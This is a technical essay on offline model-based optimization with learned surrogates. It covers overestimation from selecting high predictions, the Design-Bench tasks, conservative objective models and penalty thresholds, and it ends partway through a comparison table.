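# The trade-off between conservatism and improvement in offline design with learned surrogates

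## Designing from a fixed dataset with a learned model

Offline model-based optimization is the problem of finding a high-value design from a fixed dataset of past measurements, without making new measurements during the search. A design is whatever the engineer chooses, such as a DNA sequence, the composition of a material, or the shape of a robot. The vector x represents a design, and f(x) is its real value, such as how strongly the DNA binds to a protein or the temperature below which the material conducts electricity without resistance. The function f is called the true objective. It has no known formula, so to learn its value at a new x, someone has to make and test the design or run a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

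Most research on such problems concerns the online setting, in which the engineer repeatedly tests a design, updates a model with the result, and picks the next design to test. In the offline setting, the engineer has N designs x₁, …, x_N with measured values y₁, …, y_N, perhaps left over from an old laboratory campaign, and must choose a design using only those records. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a survey by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) that appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026, describes this as a zero-round version of active learning. An online search seeks out designs whose value is uncertain because testing them is informative, but offline no test follows, so the uncertainty is only a risk.

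### Fitting a surrogate and climbing it

The basic method has two stages. The engineer first fits a surrogate, a model f̂ that predicts a design's value and that is usually a neural network. This is ordinary regression, which adjusts the network's parameters to make the mean squared error on the dataset as small as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The surrogate then takes the place of the true objective, and the engineer searches it by gradient ascent. The gradient ∇f̂(x) is the direction in which a small change to x raises the prediction fastest. Starting from a good design in the dataset, the search repeats the update

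xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ)

for T steps, where η is the step size. The last design, x_T, is the one the engineer submits for testing or manufacture. A DNA sequence does not allow small changes, so for discrete designs the engineer typically replaces each letter with continuous numbers, such as log-probabilities over the four possible letters, and climbs in those.

This procedure provides no way to decide how far x should move. The step size and the number of steps together roughly determine the distance, but the surrogate's prediction doesn't help in choosing either, because it rises at nearly every step whether or not the true value does.

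### Why a search for high predictions finds errors

The overestimation at a design x is the amount by which the surrogate's prediction exceeds the true value, f̂(x) − f(x). A surrogate can be right on average and still overestimate the designs a search selects, because the search selects those with the highest predictions. A prediction can be high because the design is good or because the error is large and positive, so selecting for high predictions favors overestimated designs as well as good ones.

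Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, bound the expected overestimation when an engineer screens N candidates and keeps the one with the highest prediction. They assume the errors average zero and have a spread of σ, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The expected overestimation is then at most 2σ√(ln N). In unfavorable cases it is at least (1 − 1/e)σΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Ma and Zhao call this overestimation the selection tax.

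*A Data-Driven Statistical Model for Predicting the Critical Temperature of a Superconductor* (Hamidieh, 2018) presents a model with a typical error of about 9.5 K on materials outside its training data and an R² of about 0.92, which most people would call accurate. If those errors were independent and normal, screening a thousand materials could inflate the prediction for the top-ranked material by 19 K or more in unfavorable cases, and by 50 K at most. By comparison, half of the materials in Hamidieh's data have a critical temperature of 20 K or less. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, and for a million the two figures are about 29 K and 71 K.

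That slow growth is only partly reassuring, because the calculation assumes errors of the same modest size everywhere, and no data limits the surrogate's errors on designs far from the dataset. Gradient ascent also follows the surrogate's slope rather than drawing candidates at random, even where the true objective has no such slope. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the field's most common benchmark, compares the resulting designs to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them wrong.

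High average accuracy does not guarantee that a surrogate's top-ranked design is good. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first. This is a worst-case construction, and real surrogates will seldom fail this badly.

### The best measured design, and how to beat it

An engineer who distrusts learned models can use the best design in the dataset, which requires no model and has already been measured. *Designs from data* (Kumar and Geng, 2021) therefore treats beating that design as a basic requirement for any offline method.

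It is not obvious that any method can reliably improve on the best measured design without new measurements. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a surrogate that has no structure, in effect a table with one entry for every possible design. Regression fills in the entries for the measured designs and leaves the rest free. If the free entries are random, the search picks the highest one, and the true value of that design could be anything. If the engineer instead sets them all to minus infinity, the search can only return the best measured design.

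What makes improvement possible is structure in the objective. Trabucco and colleagues give the simplest case, an objective that is a sum over separate parts of the design:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here each x_k is a different group of the design's variables. The dataset may contain the best setting of every group even if no single design has them all. A surrogate that captures each group's separate contribution makes it possible to combine these settings in one design.

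Their toy example has two variables and the objective f(x, y) = −x² − y², which has its maximum of 0 at (0, 0). Suppose the data include the points (0, 2) and (2, 0), each with a value of −4, and nothing nearer the maximum. Each point has one variable at its best value. When Trabucco and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on a model fitted to data of this kind, it reached a design much better than any in the dataset.

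Kuba and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the parts may overlap. Their bound on how far the chosen design falls short of the best one includes a term for coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the designs one would like to choose. When the surrogate uses the structure, the data need to cover only the best setting of each part rather than whole designs. For DNA sequences of eight letters, sampled uniformly, the coverage term is 4⁸ = 65,536 if the surrogate treats each sequence as a unit, but 4 if every letter contributes on its own. In a small experiment with binary variables, where the objective was a sum of products of neighboring variables, a method that used this structure stayed close to the optimum as the number of variables grew, while the best measured design fell further short of it.

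The data also have to vary in the right way. Kumar and Geng point out that no improvement would be possible if all the points in the toy example lay along a thin line parallel to the x-axis, because the data would contain no information about the effect of y. The guarantee of Kuba and colleagues is likewise vacuous when the contributions of two parts are perfectly correlated across the dataset, because regression cannot separate their effects on the value.

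It is harder to say how closely real objectives resemble a sum. Trabucco and colleagues suggest that a protein's fluorescence splits naturally into functions of neighboring amino acids. But Kim and colleagues note that changing one amino acid can shift a protein's properties abruptly, and Trabucco and colleagues found that turning the base of one leg on a simulated robot, while holding everything else constant, could ruin its performance. An objective with such abrupt effects can still be a sum, since one part's contribution may itself change abruptly, but it is much harder to learn from sparse data. The argument shows that improvement is possible for some objectives and some datasets, but engineers still have to judge whether their problem is such a case.

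### Staying near the data and leaving it

In the toy example, the winning design lies away from every measured point, as it must to be an improvement. But the surrogate's predictions are less reliable the further a design is from the data. Trabucco and colleagues call this conflict between predictability and improvement one of the core challenges of the field, and it remains one. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the key difficulty is that the data may cover the high-value region poorly, so the search moves to where the model is unreliable.

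Moving away from the dataset in an arbitrary direction is usually a bad idea. For several of their tasks, Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs uniformly at random from the design space, and these generally scored below the best design in the dataset. Good designs seem to occupy a thin region of a very large space, and the measured designs lie in or near that region because people had reasons for making them.

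Conservatism means any technique that keeps designs near the data or lowers the surrogate's predictions away from it. The regularization strength, such as the weight on a penalty, sets how much conservatism the engineer applies. Kim and colleagues sort the field's methods into two overlapping families. The first trains the surrogate to make cautious or smooth predictions where it has no data. The second trains a generative model, which learns to produce new, plausible designs, and steers it toward designs with high values.

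### The Design-Bench benchmark

To compare methods, researchers need problems where they can check how good the submitted designs are. Design-Bench provides eight such tasks, each with a dataset and an oracle, which evaluates designs in place of the true objective. *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) calls it the most widely used benchmark for such methods. The table describes six of the tasks, and the other two concern the architecture of an image classifier and the activity of drug molecules.

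| Task | What the design is | Variables | Training designs | Withheld from training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence that should bind to a protein | 8 letters | 32,898 | top half | table of measurements |
| TF Bind 10 | the same, with longer sequences | 10 letters | 50,000 | top half | table of measurements |
| Superconductor | amount of each element in a material | 86 | 17,010 | top 20% | random forest |
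| Ant | limb sizes, positions and angles of a four-legged robot that should run fast | 60 | 10,004 | about the top 60% | simulator |
| D'Kitty | the same for another robot, which should reach a set location | 56 | 10,004 | about the top 60% | simulator |
| Hopper | weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot | 5,126 | 3,200 | nothing | simulator |

The withheld designs make the benchmark a test of improvement. In Superconductor, for instance, the full dataset has 21,263 materials, but a method is given only the 80% with the lowest critical temperatures. Better materials certainly exist, and the benchmark tests whether the method can move toward them.

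The Design-Bench paper describes removing the top 40% of the designs for the two robot-shape tasks, which would leave 60% for training. The training sets in use are smaller. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) lists 10,004 designs out of 25,009, or 40%.

Hopper is unusual because none of the data is withheld, so a method must beat the best design in the whole dataset. Recent studies often leave the task out. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) excludes it because of a problem with how the task normalizes its designs, and the 2024 paper on guided trajectories excludes it because the task's oracle gives inconsistent results.

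The oracles differ in reliability. For TF Bind, laboratory measurements exist for every possible sequence, so the oracle looks up the answer. For Superconductor, Trabucco and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to the full dataset. Its ranking of materials outside its training data has a correlation of about 0.92 with the measured ranking. This oracle was fitted to more data than contestants can use to train their surrogates, but it still makes errors.

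Under the benchmark's rules, a method may not consult the oracle before it submits, even to tune its settings. It then submits 128 candidate designs. The headline result is the value of the best of the 128, averaged over eight independent runs, and Trabucco and colleagues report the median candidate as well. To put the tasks on a common scale they convert each value y into a normalized score:

score = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

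The minimum and maximum come from the full dataset, including designs the method never saw, so a score above 1 would mean beating every design in that dataset. Superconductor's critical temperatures range from 0.00021 K to 185.0 K. Plain gradient ascent, run for 200 steps from the 128 best training designs, reached 95.789 K, so its score is 95.789 / 185.0, or 0.518. The best training design scores 0.400, or 74 K. According to the random forest, gradient ascent improved on that design by about 22 K but remained far below the best material in the hidden part of the dataset.

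It is easy to choose the wrong scale. Kim and colleagues define the same formula with the minimum and maximum of the offline dataset. If "offline dataset" means only the training designs, the best training design would score 1 and the gradient ascent result about 1.29.

The survey is fairly critical of how methods are tested. Kim and colleagues think the TF Bind search spaces are so small that even simple gradient ascent does very well, which makes it hard to tell methods apart, and they warn that a method can exploit a learned oracle, such as the one for Superconductor. They add that benchmark results often don't show whether a gain came from a better surrogate, a better search or luck. They also list the number of gradient steps among the settings that are hard to choose without access to the true objective. Trabucco and colleagues had fixed this number at 200 and left an offline rule for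 choosing it to future work.

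## How true value rises and then falls as designs leave the data

A search that starts from a good measured design often improves it for a while and then makes it worse. Let x_r be the design that the search reaches at distance r from the starting design x₀. The frontier is the curve of the true value f(x_r) plotted against r. Its shape depends on the surrogate and the search method, which determine x_r, as well as on the objective.

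### Predicted gain minus overestimation

The true gain at distance r is f(x_r) − f(x₀). Adding and subtracting the surrogate's prediction splits it into two parts:

f(x_r) − f(x₀) = [f̂(x_r) − f(x₀)] − [f̂(x_r) − f(x_r)]

The first bracket is the predicted gain, which is the prediction for the new design minus the measured value of the old one. The second is the overestimation. Before testing the new design, an engineer can compute the predicted gain but not the overestimation, which depends on the design's true value.

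If the predicted gain and the overestimation both change smoothly with r, the frontier peaks where they grow at the same rate. Before the peak, moving a little further adds more predicted gain than overestimation, and after it the reverse is true. The overestimation may already be large at the peak, so a design can fall well short of its prediction and still be the best one the search could have found. Further out, the overestimation grows to equal the whole predicted gain, and the design is no better than the starting design.

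Overestimation tends to grow with distance from the data, partly because the data thin out and partly because errors accumulate. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes this accumulation as error propagation, in which a gradient step that follows a false slope leads to a design where the surrogate is even less reliable. Errors at designs the search never visits do no harm. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* proves that accuracy along the search path is enough for a good result in several classes of problem, including gradient descent on bowl-shaped functions.

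### A frontier measured in the laboratory

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues measured something close to a frontier for GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They trained eight surrogates, ranging from a linear model to ensembles of 100 networks, on versions of the protein with one or two mutations. They then searched each surrogate for designs with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. For each surrogate, they took 41 designs at each distance and tested them on the surface of yeast cells.

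At 5 and 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the linear model and from a simple fully connected network bound more strongly than the natural protein. The success rate fell sharply beyond 10 mutations. When the team retested ten of the binding designs individually, all five with 5 to 10 mutations beat the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations did worse. True value therefore peaked well outside the training data but before 20 mutations.

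Designs from the other surrogates began to fail at different distances from the data. Single convolutional networks, which look for patterns that recur along the protein, produced few strong binders at 10 mutations, although ensembles of them did as well as the simple models. The distance also depended on the property being measured. Some convolutional designs with 40 or 50 mutations no longer bound to antibodies but still appeared on the cell surface, a sign that they had folded.

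### A worked example

Suppose the true gain at distance r from the best known design, x₀, is 2r − r², while the surrogate predicts a gain of 2r. The surrogate has the right slope at x₀ but misses the curvature, as it might if all its data lay close to x₀. It therefore overestimates the gain by r². The predicted gain grows at a rate of 2 and the overestimation at a rate of 2r, so the true gain peaks at r = 1, where it equals 1. It falls back to zero by r = 2.

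The engineer doesn't know any of this and limits the search by subtracting a penalty, λr², from the prediction. The search then maximizes 2r − λr² and stops where the derivative, 2 − 2λr, is zero. This happens at r = 1/λ, where the true gain is 2/λ − 1/λ². Limiting the number of gradient steps would have a similar effect, because the surrogate's slope is constant here and so each step covers the same distance.

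| Penalty weight λ | Distance r | Predicted gain | Overestimation | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

The best setting is λ = 1 because the penalty then equals the overestimation exactly, and the search in effect maximizes the true objective.

### Why predictions do not reveal the peak

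The predicted gain rises in every row of the table, from 0.5 to 8, with no visible change where the true gain peaks. If the true gain were instead 2r − r²/4, the surrogate could make exactly the same predictions, but the peak would be at r = 4 and the best setting would be λ = 0.25. No rule based on the predictions alone can therefore identify the best setting in both cases.

Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks on the same GB1 data, varying only the random numbers from which training started. The networks' predictions were similar within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged more and more further away, where some were too extreme to be plausible. An implausible prediction is a good reason to stay closer to the data, but disagreement between networks is harder to use. It began to grow just outside the training data, while designs with 5 to 10 mutations were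 still improvements, so an engineer who stopped at the first sign of disagreement would have stopped too early.

*Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) defines a measure of the surrogate's error on the designs a search proposes. For each design, it takes the absolute difference between the true probability that the design meets a target and the surrogate's estimate of that probability. The average of these differences is the "oracle gap", "oracle" being the paper's word for the surrogate. If the gap is at most ε, the true success rate is within ε of the predicted one. Knowing the gap would tell an engineer how far to trust a search, but Fannjiang and Listgarten write that it is not clear how to estimate it.

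In a benchmark, researchers can measure the true value of designs throughout the search, which an engineer working offline cannot do. In *SOO-Bench*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked this value through 150 steps of optimization, because in practice nobody knows when to stop. Some methods produced worse designs at step 150 than at step 100, which they attribute to the search entering regions the data do not cover. By contrast, a conservative method sometimes settled on poor designs and stopped improving.

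The data may not determine where the best design is, even when the objective is simple. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reviews a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex, or bowl-shaped, functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can query such a function can find its minimum efficiently, and a model can learn the function to good average accuracy. But no algorithm given only a reasonable number of random samples can guarantee a value within much less than 1/2 of the minimum. This is a worst-case result, but it rules out any general method for finding the best design from data alone.

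### When too little caution costs more than too much

In the table, λ = 4 and λ = 0.25 each differ from the best setting by a factor of four. Being too cautious (λ = 4) lowers true value by 0.56 relative to the best setting, while being too bold (λ = 0.25) lowers it by 9, which is 16 times as much.

The true gain can be rewritten as 1 − (r − 1)², which is symmetric around the peak, so stopping 0.5 too early loses exactly as much as stopping 0.5 too late. The asymmetry therefore comes from two sources other than the frontier itself. First, distance cannot be negative, so stopping too early can lose at most 1, the whole of the available gain, while the loss from going too far has no limit. Second, distance is the reciprocal of λ, so dividing λ by four moves the stopping point out by 3 from the peak, but multiplying it by four moves it in by only 0.75.

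Real objectives can be just as lopsided. In one of Qian and colleagues' tasks, a design is a spacecraft's route to Mercury, and its value is minus the total velocity change it requires. The best route in the dataset scored about −152 and the best known route scores −8.6, so no method could gain much more than 143. After 50 steps, CMA-ES, a classical evolutionary search, averaged −39, while CCDDEA, another evolutionary method, averaged about −59,300. The spread across CCDDEA's eight runs is about what a single disastrous run would produce. Qian and colleagues compared methods rather than levels of caution, so these results show how much can be gained or lost more than the effect of any caution setting.

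The asymmetry can also reverse. Suppose the engineer will test the new design and keep the old one if the new one is worse. The gain then never falls below zero, and λ = 0.25 yields 0 instead of −8. Suppose also that the search supplies 100 designs at each distance, and that their true gains vary independently around 2r − r² with a standard deviation of r. The best of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain of the best design is 4.5r − r². From λ = 4 down to λ = 0.25, the five settings now yield about 1.1, 2, 3.5, 5 and 2. The highest gain comes from λ = 0.5, which gained nothing before, and the least conservative setting, λ = 0.25, beats the most conservative, λ = 4.

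Bold search makes sense here because a bad candidate wastes only one test. Ma and Zhao studied a similar situation, in which candidates take almost no effort to generate and only those the surrogate scores highest get a true evaluation. They found that over a campaign of 100 designs, screening with a surrogate that had passed an audit cut the number of true evaluations by a factor of 14, including those used to train and audit it.

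Caution is also less attractive when the starting design is poor. In *ROMO*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023) study problems in which some variables are fixed, such as the antenna angles of a mobile network, and the measured designs that fit these constraints are mostly mediocre. They argue that excessive caution does little harm when a search starts from the top designs, because at worst the search misses some better ones. But a search from a mediocre design has to cross a region with little data to reach a good one, and it can get stuck partway if the surrogate predicts low values there.

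The evidence that conservatism leads to better designs is mixed. Conservative objective models train the surrogate to predict lower values away from the data. When Chen and colleagues used them on a three-variable test function, designs got stuck at points that were not local peaks, but the average final value was still slightly higher than with plain gradient ascent (1.13 against 1.00). On a task of balancing load between mobile base stations, plain gradient ascent was ahead by about one point in 93, which is within the variation between runs.

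### Three kinds of distance from the data

The worked example uses a single r, but "far from the data" can mean at least three things. The simplest is distance in design space, such as the number of changed letters in a sequence or the straight-line distance between two vectors.

A second meaning is low density: the process that produced the dataset would rarely have produced such a design. Fannjiang and Listgarten measure this by weighting each measured design xᵢ by wᵢ, its probability under the search's current distribution divided by its probability under the data distribution. The effective sample size is then

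nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If the search distribution matches the distribution of measured designs, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size nₑ equals the number of measured designs. As the search moves into regions with little data, a few designs carry most of the weight and nₑ falls toward 1. KL divergence also measures how much the two distributions differ.

The third meaning is high model uncertainty, which engineers often estimate from how much separately trained surrogates disagree. Fannjiang and Listgarten warn that uncertainty estimates become unreliable beyond the training data.

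A small change to a design can greatly reduce its true value. In the D'Kitty task, Trabucco and colleagues ruined a robot by turning the base of one leg, varying the leg's orientation only between 135 and 180 degrees. The ruined robot shared 55 of its 56 parameters with the original, so the two were very close in design space.

The ruined robot's density could still be low. To begin their dataset, Trabucco and colleagues added normally distributed noise to all 56 parameters of a default robot, then ran an optimizer from the noisy designs. Two of these noisy designs typically lie about √(2 × 56), or 10.6, standard deviations apart. Suppose that turning the leg moved one parameter from its default to four standard deviations away. The new robot would be much closer to the original than two noisy designs usually are to each other, but its density under the noise would be about 3,000 (e⁸) times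 lower. The networks in an ensemble might still agree about the new robot, since they would all have learned from the same few examples with the leg in that position. A limit on design distance or on disagreement would then allow the ruined robot, but a limit on density would exclude it.

The same distance in design space can carry very different risks. In *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on mutants of several fluorescent proteins and used the networks to design new versions with up to 48 mutations. At 48 mutations, 8% of the designs based on one protein glowed, compared with 50–60% of those based on another.

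Surprisingly, the network's designs were more successful when they started from the more fragile protein, which typically stopped glowing after three or four random mutations. Its data contained many examples of mutations that are harmless alone but harmful together, and Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues think the network learned to avoid those combinations. Of the measured mutants with six mutations that should have glowed if each mutation acted independently, only 32% did. All 12 of the network's designs with exactly six mutations glowed. The comparison somewhat favors the network because its 12 designs were its top-ranked ones, while the mutants were random.

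## What penalty strength controls

The penalty λr² in the worked example acts during the search and leaves the surrogate unchanged. An engineer can instead build the conservatism into the surrogate during training and then search it as usual. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced conservative objective models (COMs), which take this approach.

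### A penalty on what gradient ascent can gain

COMs training alternates between two steps. The first runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, starting from measured designs. The designs it reaches, here called ascent designs, are the ones most likely to mislead a search. The second step adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce the loss

½ · mean over data of (f̂(x) − y)² + α · (mean f̂ over ascent designs − mean f̂ over data)

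The first term is ordinary regression. The second lowers predictions at the ascent designs and raises them at the measured ones, and α sets the weight of this second term relative to the first.

The penalty raises predictions for measured designs because lowering predictions for other designs would otherwise reduce them too. Sotirov, Paine and colleagues (2025) tested the raising and lowering parts separately in *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization*, using a quantum circuit as the surrogate. On a function with many local peaks, they needed both parts to get good designs that also differed enough from the data.

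Each ascent design started as a measured design, so the bracket in the loss is the average amount by which 50 steps of gradient ascent raise the prediction, called here the average rise, R. The penalty raises the loss when the surrogate has slopes that a search can climb, whether or not the true objective has the same slopes.

After training, the search starts from the best measured design and moves toward designs for which the surrogate predicts higher values. It stops after 50 steps so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

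### From no penalty to a very large one

A surrogate with one variable shows what α does. Suppose f̂(x) = wx + b, and both x and y have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the dataset, with correlation c. Ordinary regression gives a slope of w = c. Let s be the number of ascent steps times the step size. Gradient ascent then moves every design by sw and raises its prediction by sw², so R = sw². If each adjustment of the surrogate treats the ascent designs as fixed, as in Trabucco and colleagues' analysis, training settles at

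w = c / (1 + αs)

With α = 0, this is ordinary regression. As α grows, the slope and the distance the search travels both shrink toward zero. At the extreme, the search returns its starting design. Trabucco and colleagues describe the same two failures for neural networks. If α is too small, the surrogate may not be conservative, and if it is too large, the search cannot leave the dataset.

Unlike a straight line, a neural network can also respond to the penalty by forming peaks at the measured designs. Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, show that the penalty closely matches the training objective of an energy-based model, which gives high scores to points resembling its data. Increasing α therefore makes the surrogate better at modeling where the data lie but worse at predicting value.

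Beckham and Pal illustrate this with points on a two-dimensional spiral. Value is highest at the center, but only points on the spiral are valid designs, and the spiral does not reach the center, so the best valid designs are on its innermost part. With the penalty weight α at 0, the surrogate's gradients pointed to the center, and with α = 50 they pointed to the spiral regardless of value. No other weight they tried produced designs both on the spiral and near the center. They attribute this to using one network for two jobs, and they got the designs they wanted by training a separate network for each. This is only one toy problem, but it suggests that increasing α can do more than shorten the search.

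### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Trabucco and colleagues do not choose α by hand. They minimize the regression error subject to a constraint:

R ≤ τ

The weight α becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts until the constraint holds. After each training step, α increases in proportion to R − τ if R is above the threshold τ. If R is below τ, α decreases, but never below zero. A smaller τ is therefore more conservative.

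The table applies this to the one-variable surrogate, with 50 steps of size 0.05 (so s = 2.5) and τ = 0.5.

| Correlation c | R without a penalty | Resulting α | Resulting slope | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.03 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In the first two rows, the constraint reduces the slope to the same value, but this takes a weight three times as large in one row as in the other. In the third row, the average rise is already below the limit, so there is no penalty. If the engineer had fixed α at 0.14 instead, the average rise would have been about 1.1, 0.5 and 0.12 in the three rows.

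Trabucco and colleagues prefer τ because the effect of α depends on the scale of the objective. If an engineer switches from kelvins to millikelvins, the squared error grows by a factor of a million but the penalty only by a thousand, so α has to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect. The researchers normalize the values in each dataset to a standard deviation of 1, so a single τ can work for many tasks.

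The dependence on units can't be the whole reason, because normalization would remove it from α as well. All three rows of the table use normalized data, yet α ranges from 0 to 0.41. The more basic difference is that α sets the weight of the penalty, and how much conservatism a given weight produces depends on the problem, whereas τ sets the result directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about constraints in deep learning generally.

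In one test, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When the weight was adjusted automatically during training, the average reached the target at 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds tested. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a fixed weight that worked, but each attempt requires another training run.

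The two formulations are equivalent when the problem is convex, because a weight equal to the Lagrange multiplier gives the same solution as the constraint. Neural network training is not convex, so such a weight may not exist. For example, Ramirez and colleagues minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But minimizing cos x + k sin x gives x = π/2 for any weight k below 1, which violates the constraint, and x = 0 for any k above 1, which is far more cautious than necessary. If COMs training behaved like this, some intermediate levels of conservatism would be impossible to reach with any fixed α. An adjustable weight can find the solution in this example, although the adjustments need damping to converge.

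Some evidence suggests that the adjustable version also performs better. The penalty in COMs comes from *Conservative Q-Learning*, a method for learning to make decisions from recorded experience. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that setting the weight through τ worked better than a fixed α of 5 on simulated robot control, and much better on harder maze tasks.

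Ramirez and colleagues' argument is about requirements that a model must meet, such as a safety limit, but nobody requires the average rise to stay below 0.5. The constraint makes a chosen level of conservatism easier to reach, though the engineer still has to choose the level.

### The thresholds in use

Trabucco and colleagues use τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks and τ = 2.0 for all discrete ones. Because they normalize the measured values, τ = 0.5 allows 50 steps of ascent to raise the prediction by an average of half a standard deviation of those values.

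The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because R depends on how far the ascent goes and the ascent steps are 40 times larger in discrete tasks. Changing the step size or the number of steps therefore in effect changes what τ means. For ROMO, Chen and colleagues used a related constraint that limits how far the surrogate's average prediction may exceed that of a second model. They set the threshold to 0.5 and 2.0 on Design-Bench tasks but to 0.01 on their test function and the mobile network task. A threshold that transfers well within a benchmark may therefore still need changing for tasks outside it.

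Trabucco and colleagues varied τ on two tasks, Hopper and the design of 50-letter DNA sequences for high gene expression, and plotted the true value of the best design against the number of gradient steps. They report that results were robust to the choice of τ, and that a higher τ made the search more stable within the range they tested.

The second finding is surprising because the same paper credits conservatism with making the search stable, and a higher τ means less conservatism. An infinite τ would remove the penalty altogether, and in a separate experiment the search was less stable without the penalty. If the finding is right, the trend must therefore reverse at some higher τ. One possible explanation is that a very low τ requires a large α, which distorts the surrogate. The plot or its description may also have the direction backwards. The paper does not discuss the conflict, so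 the result is weak evidence for either raising or lowering τ.

Sotirov and colleagues tried τ = 0.05, 0.1 and 1 on a smooth function of two variables, training on 100 random datasets of 20 points each. Design quality changed little between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1. This supports the claim of robustness, but only for a small and easy problem.

IGNITE, the method in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), puts a threshold, ε, on a different property of the surrogate: how much its average prediction can change when its parameters change slightly. It approximates this change by the size of the gradient with respect to the parameters, not the design, and again enforces the threshold with a Lagrange multiplier.

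The setting behaves much like τ. Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to COMs and to plain gradient ascent, and tried seven values of the setting from 0.01 to 0.5. The lowest values could worsen results because the surrogate no longer fitted the data well, and the highest because it remained too sensitive. They chose 0.1 after comparing the true scores of the resulting designs, which an engineer working offline could not do.

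### What the COMs guarantee covers

Proposition 1 of Trabucco and colleagues concerns the average overestimation at the ascent designs. If α is large enough, then

mean of f̂(x_T) ≤ mean of f(x_T)

where x_T is the ascent design reached from each measured design. In other words, the surrogate underestimates these designs on average, or at least does not overestimate them.

The proof compares a training step that includes the penalty with one that does not. The penalty lowers the average prediction at the ascent designs by an amount proportional to α, and with a large enough α these reductions outweigh the overestimation. The argument needs several assumptions:

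- The true objective changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the surrogate can change by up to a sufficiently larger amount, L̂. Otherwise its predictions could not fall below the true values quickly enough away from the data.
- The network behaves like an extremely wide one trained in small steps, so that its predictions respond almost linearly to changes in its parameters. The matrix describing how training on one design affects predictions for another (the neural tangent kernel) must be positive semi-definite.
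- Gradient ascent includes random noise, so that it has some chance of reaching any design. The method as used has no such noise.

Even when these assumptions hold, the proposition does not give a value for α, because the required weight depends on the overestimation, which is unknown. The proposition also applies to an average over searches from all the measured designs, while the engineer searches from the best one. Trabucco and colleagues note that, for the final design, the bound needs an extra offset that depends on L̂ and on how far that design is from the other ascent designs.

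Meeting the constraint R ≤ τ also does not make α large. In the last row of the table, α is zero, so the surrogate is an ordinary regression. It satisfies the constraint, but if the true objective levels off beyond the data, it overestimates the value of designs found there.

More importantly, a surrogate that underestimates true values can still lead the search to a worse design. Suppose the best measured design has a true value of 10, but the conservative surrogate predicts only 4 for it. The search then moves to a design with a prediction of 5 and a true value of 6. The surrogate underestimates the new design, as the proposition guarantees, but the new design's true value is 4 lower than that of the best measured design.

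An underestimate would guarantee improvement if it held for the submitted design and the prediction exceeded the starting design's measured value, which is 10 in the example. But increasing α to ensure an underestimate also lowers predictions away from the data, making it harder for them to exceed that value. A penalty so strong that the search never leaves the starting design would also avoid overestimation, provided the surrogate is right on average for the measured designs.

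### When the penalty traps a search

Chen and colleagues argue that too much conservatism can trap a search that starts from a mediocre design. They tested this on the three-variable Hartmann function, which has several local peaks and a maximum of 3.86. They sampled 12,000 points, removed the 1,000 best and the 1,000 worst, and trained surrogates on the rest. Each search could change two variables while the third stayed fixed. They divided the data into 50 groups by the value of the fixed variable and started searches from the two worst points in each group.

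The ROMO paper reports a similar test on TF Bind 8, starting from the 128 worst sequences and allowing changes to seven of the eight letters. The table compares plain gradient ascent, COMs and the better version of ROMO, averaged over five runs.

| Result | Starting designs | Gradient ascent | COMs | ROMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
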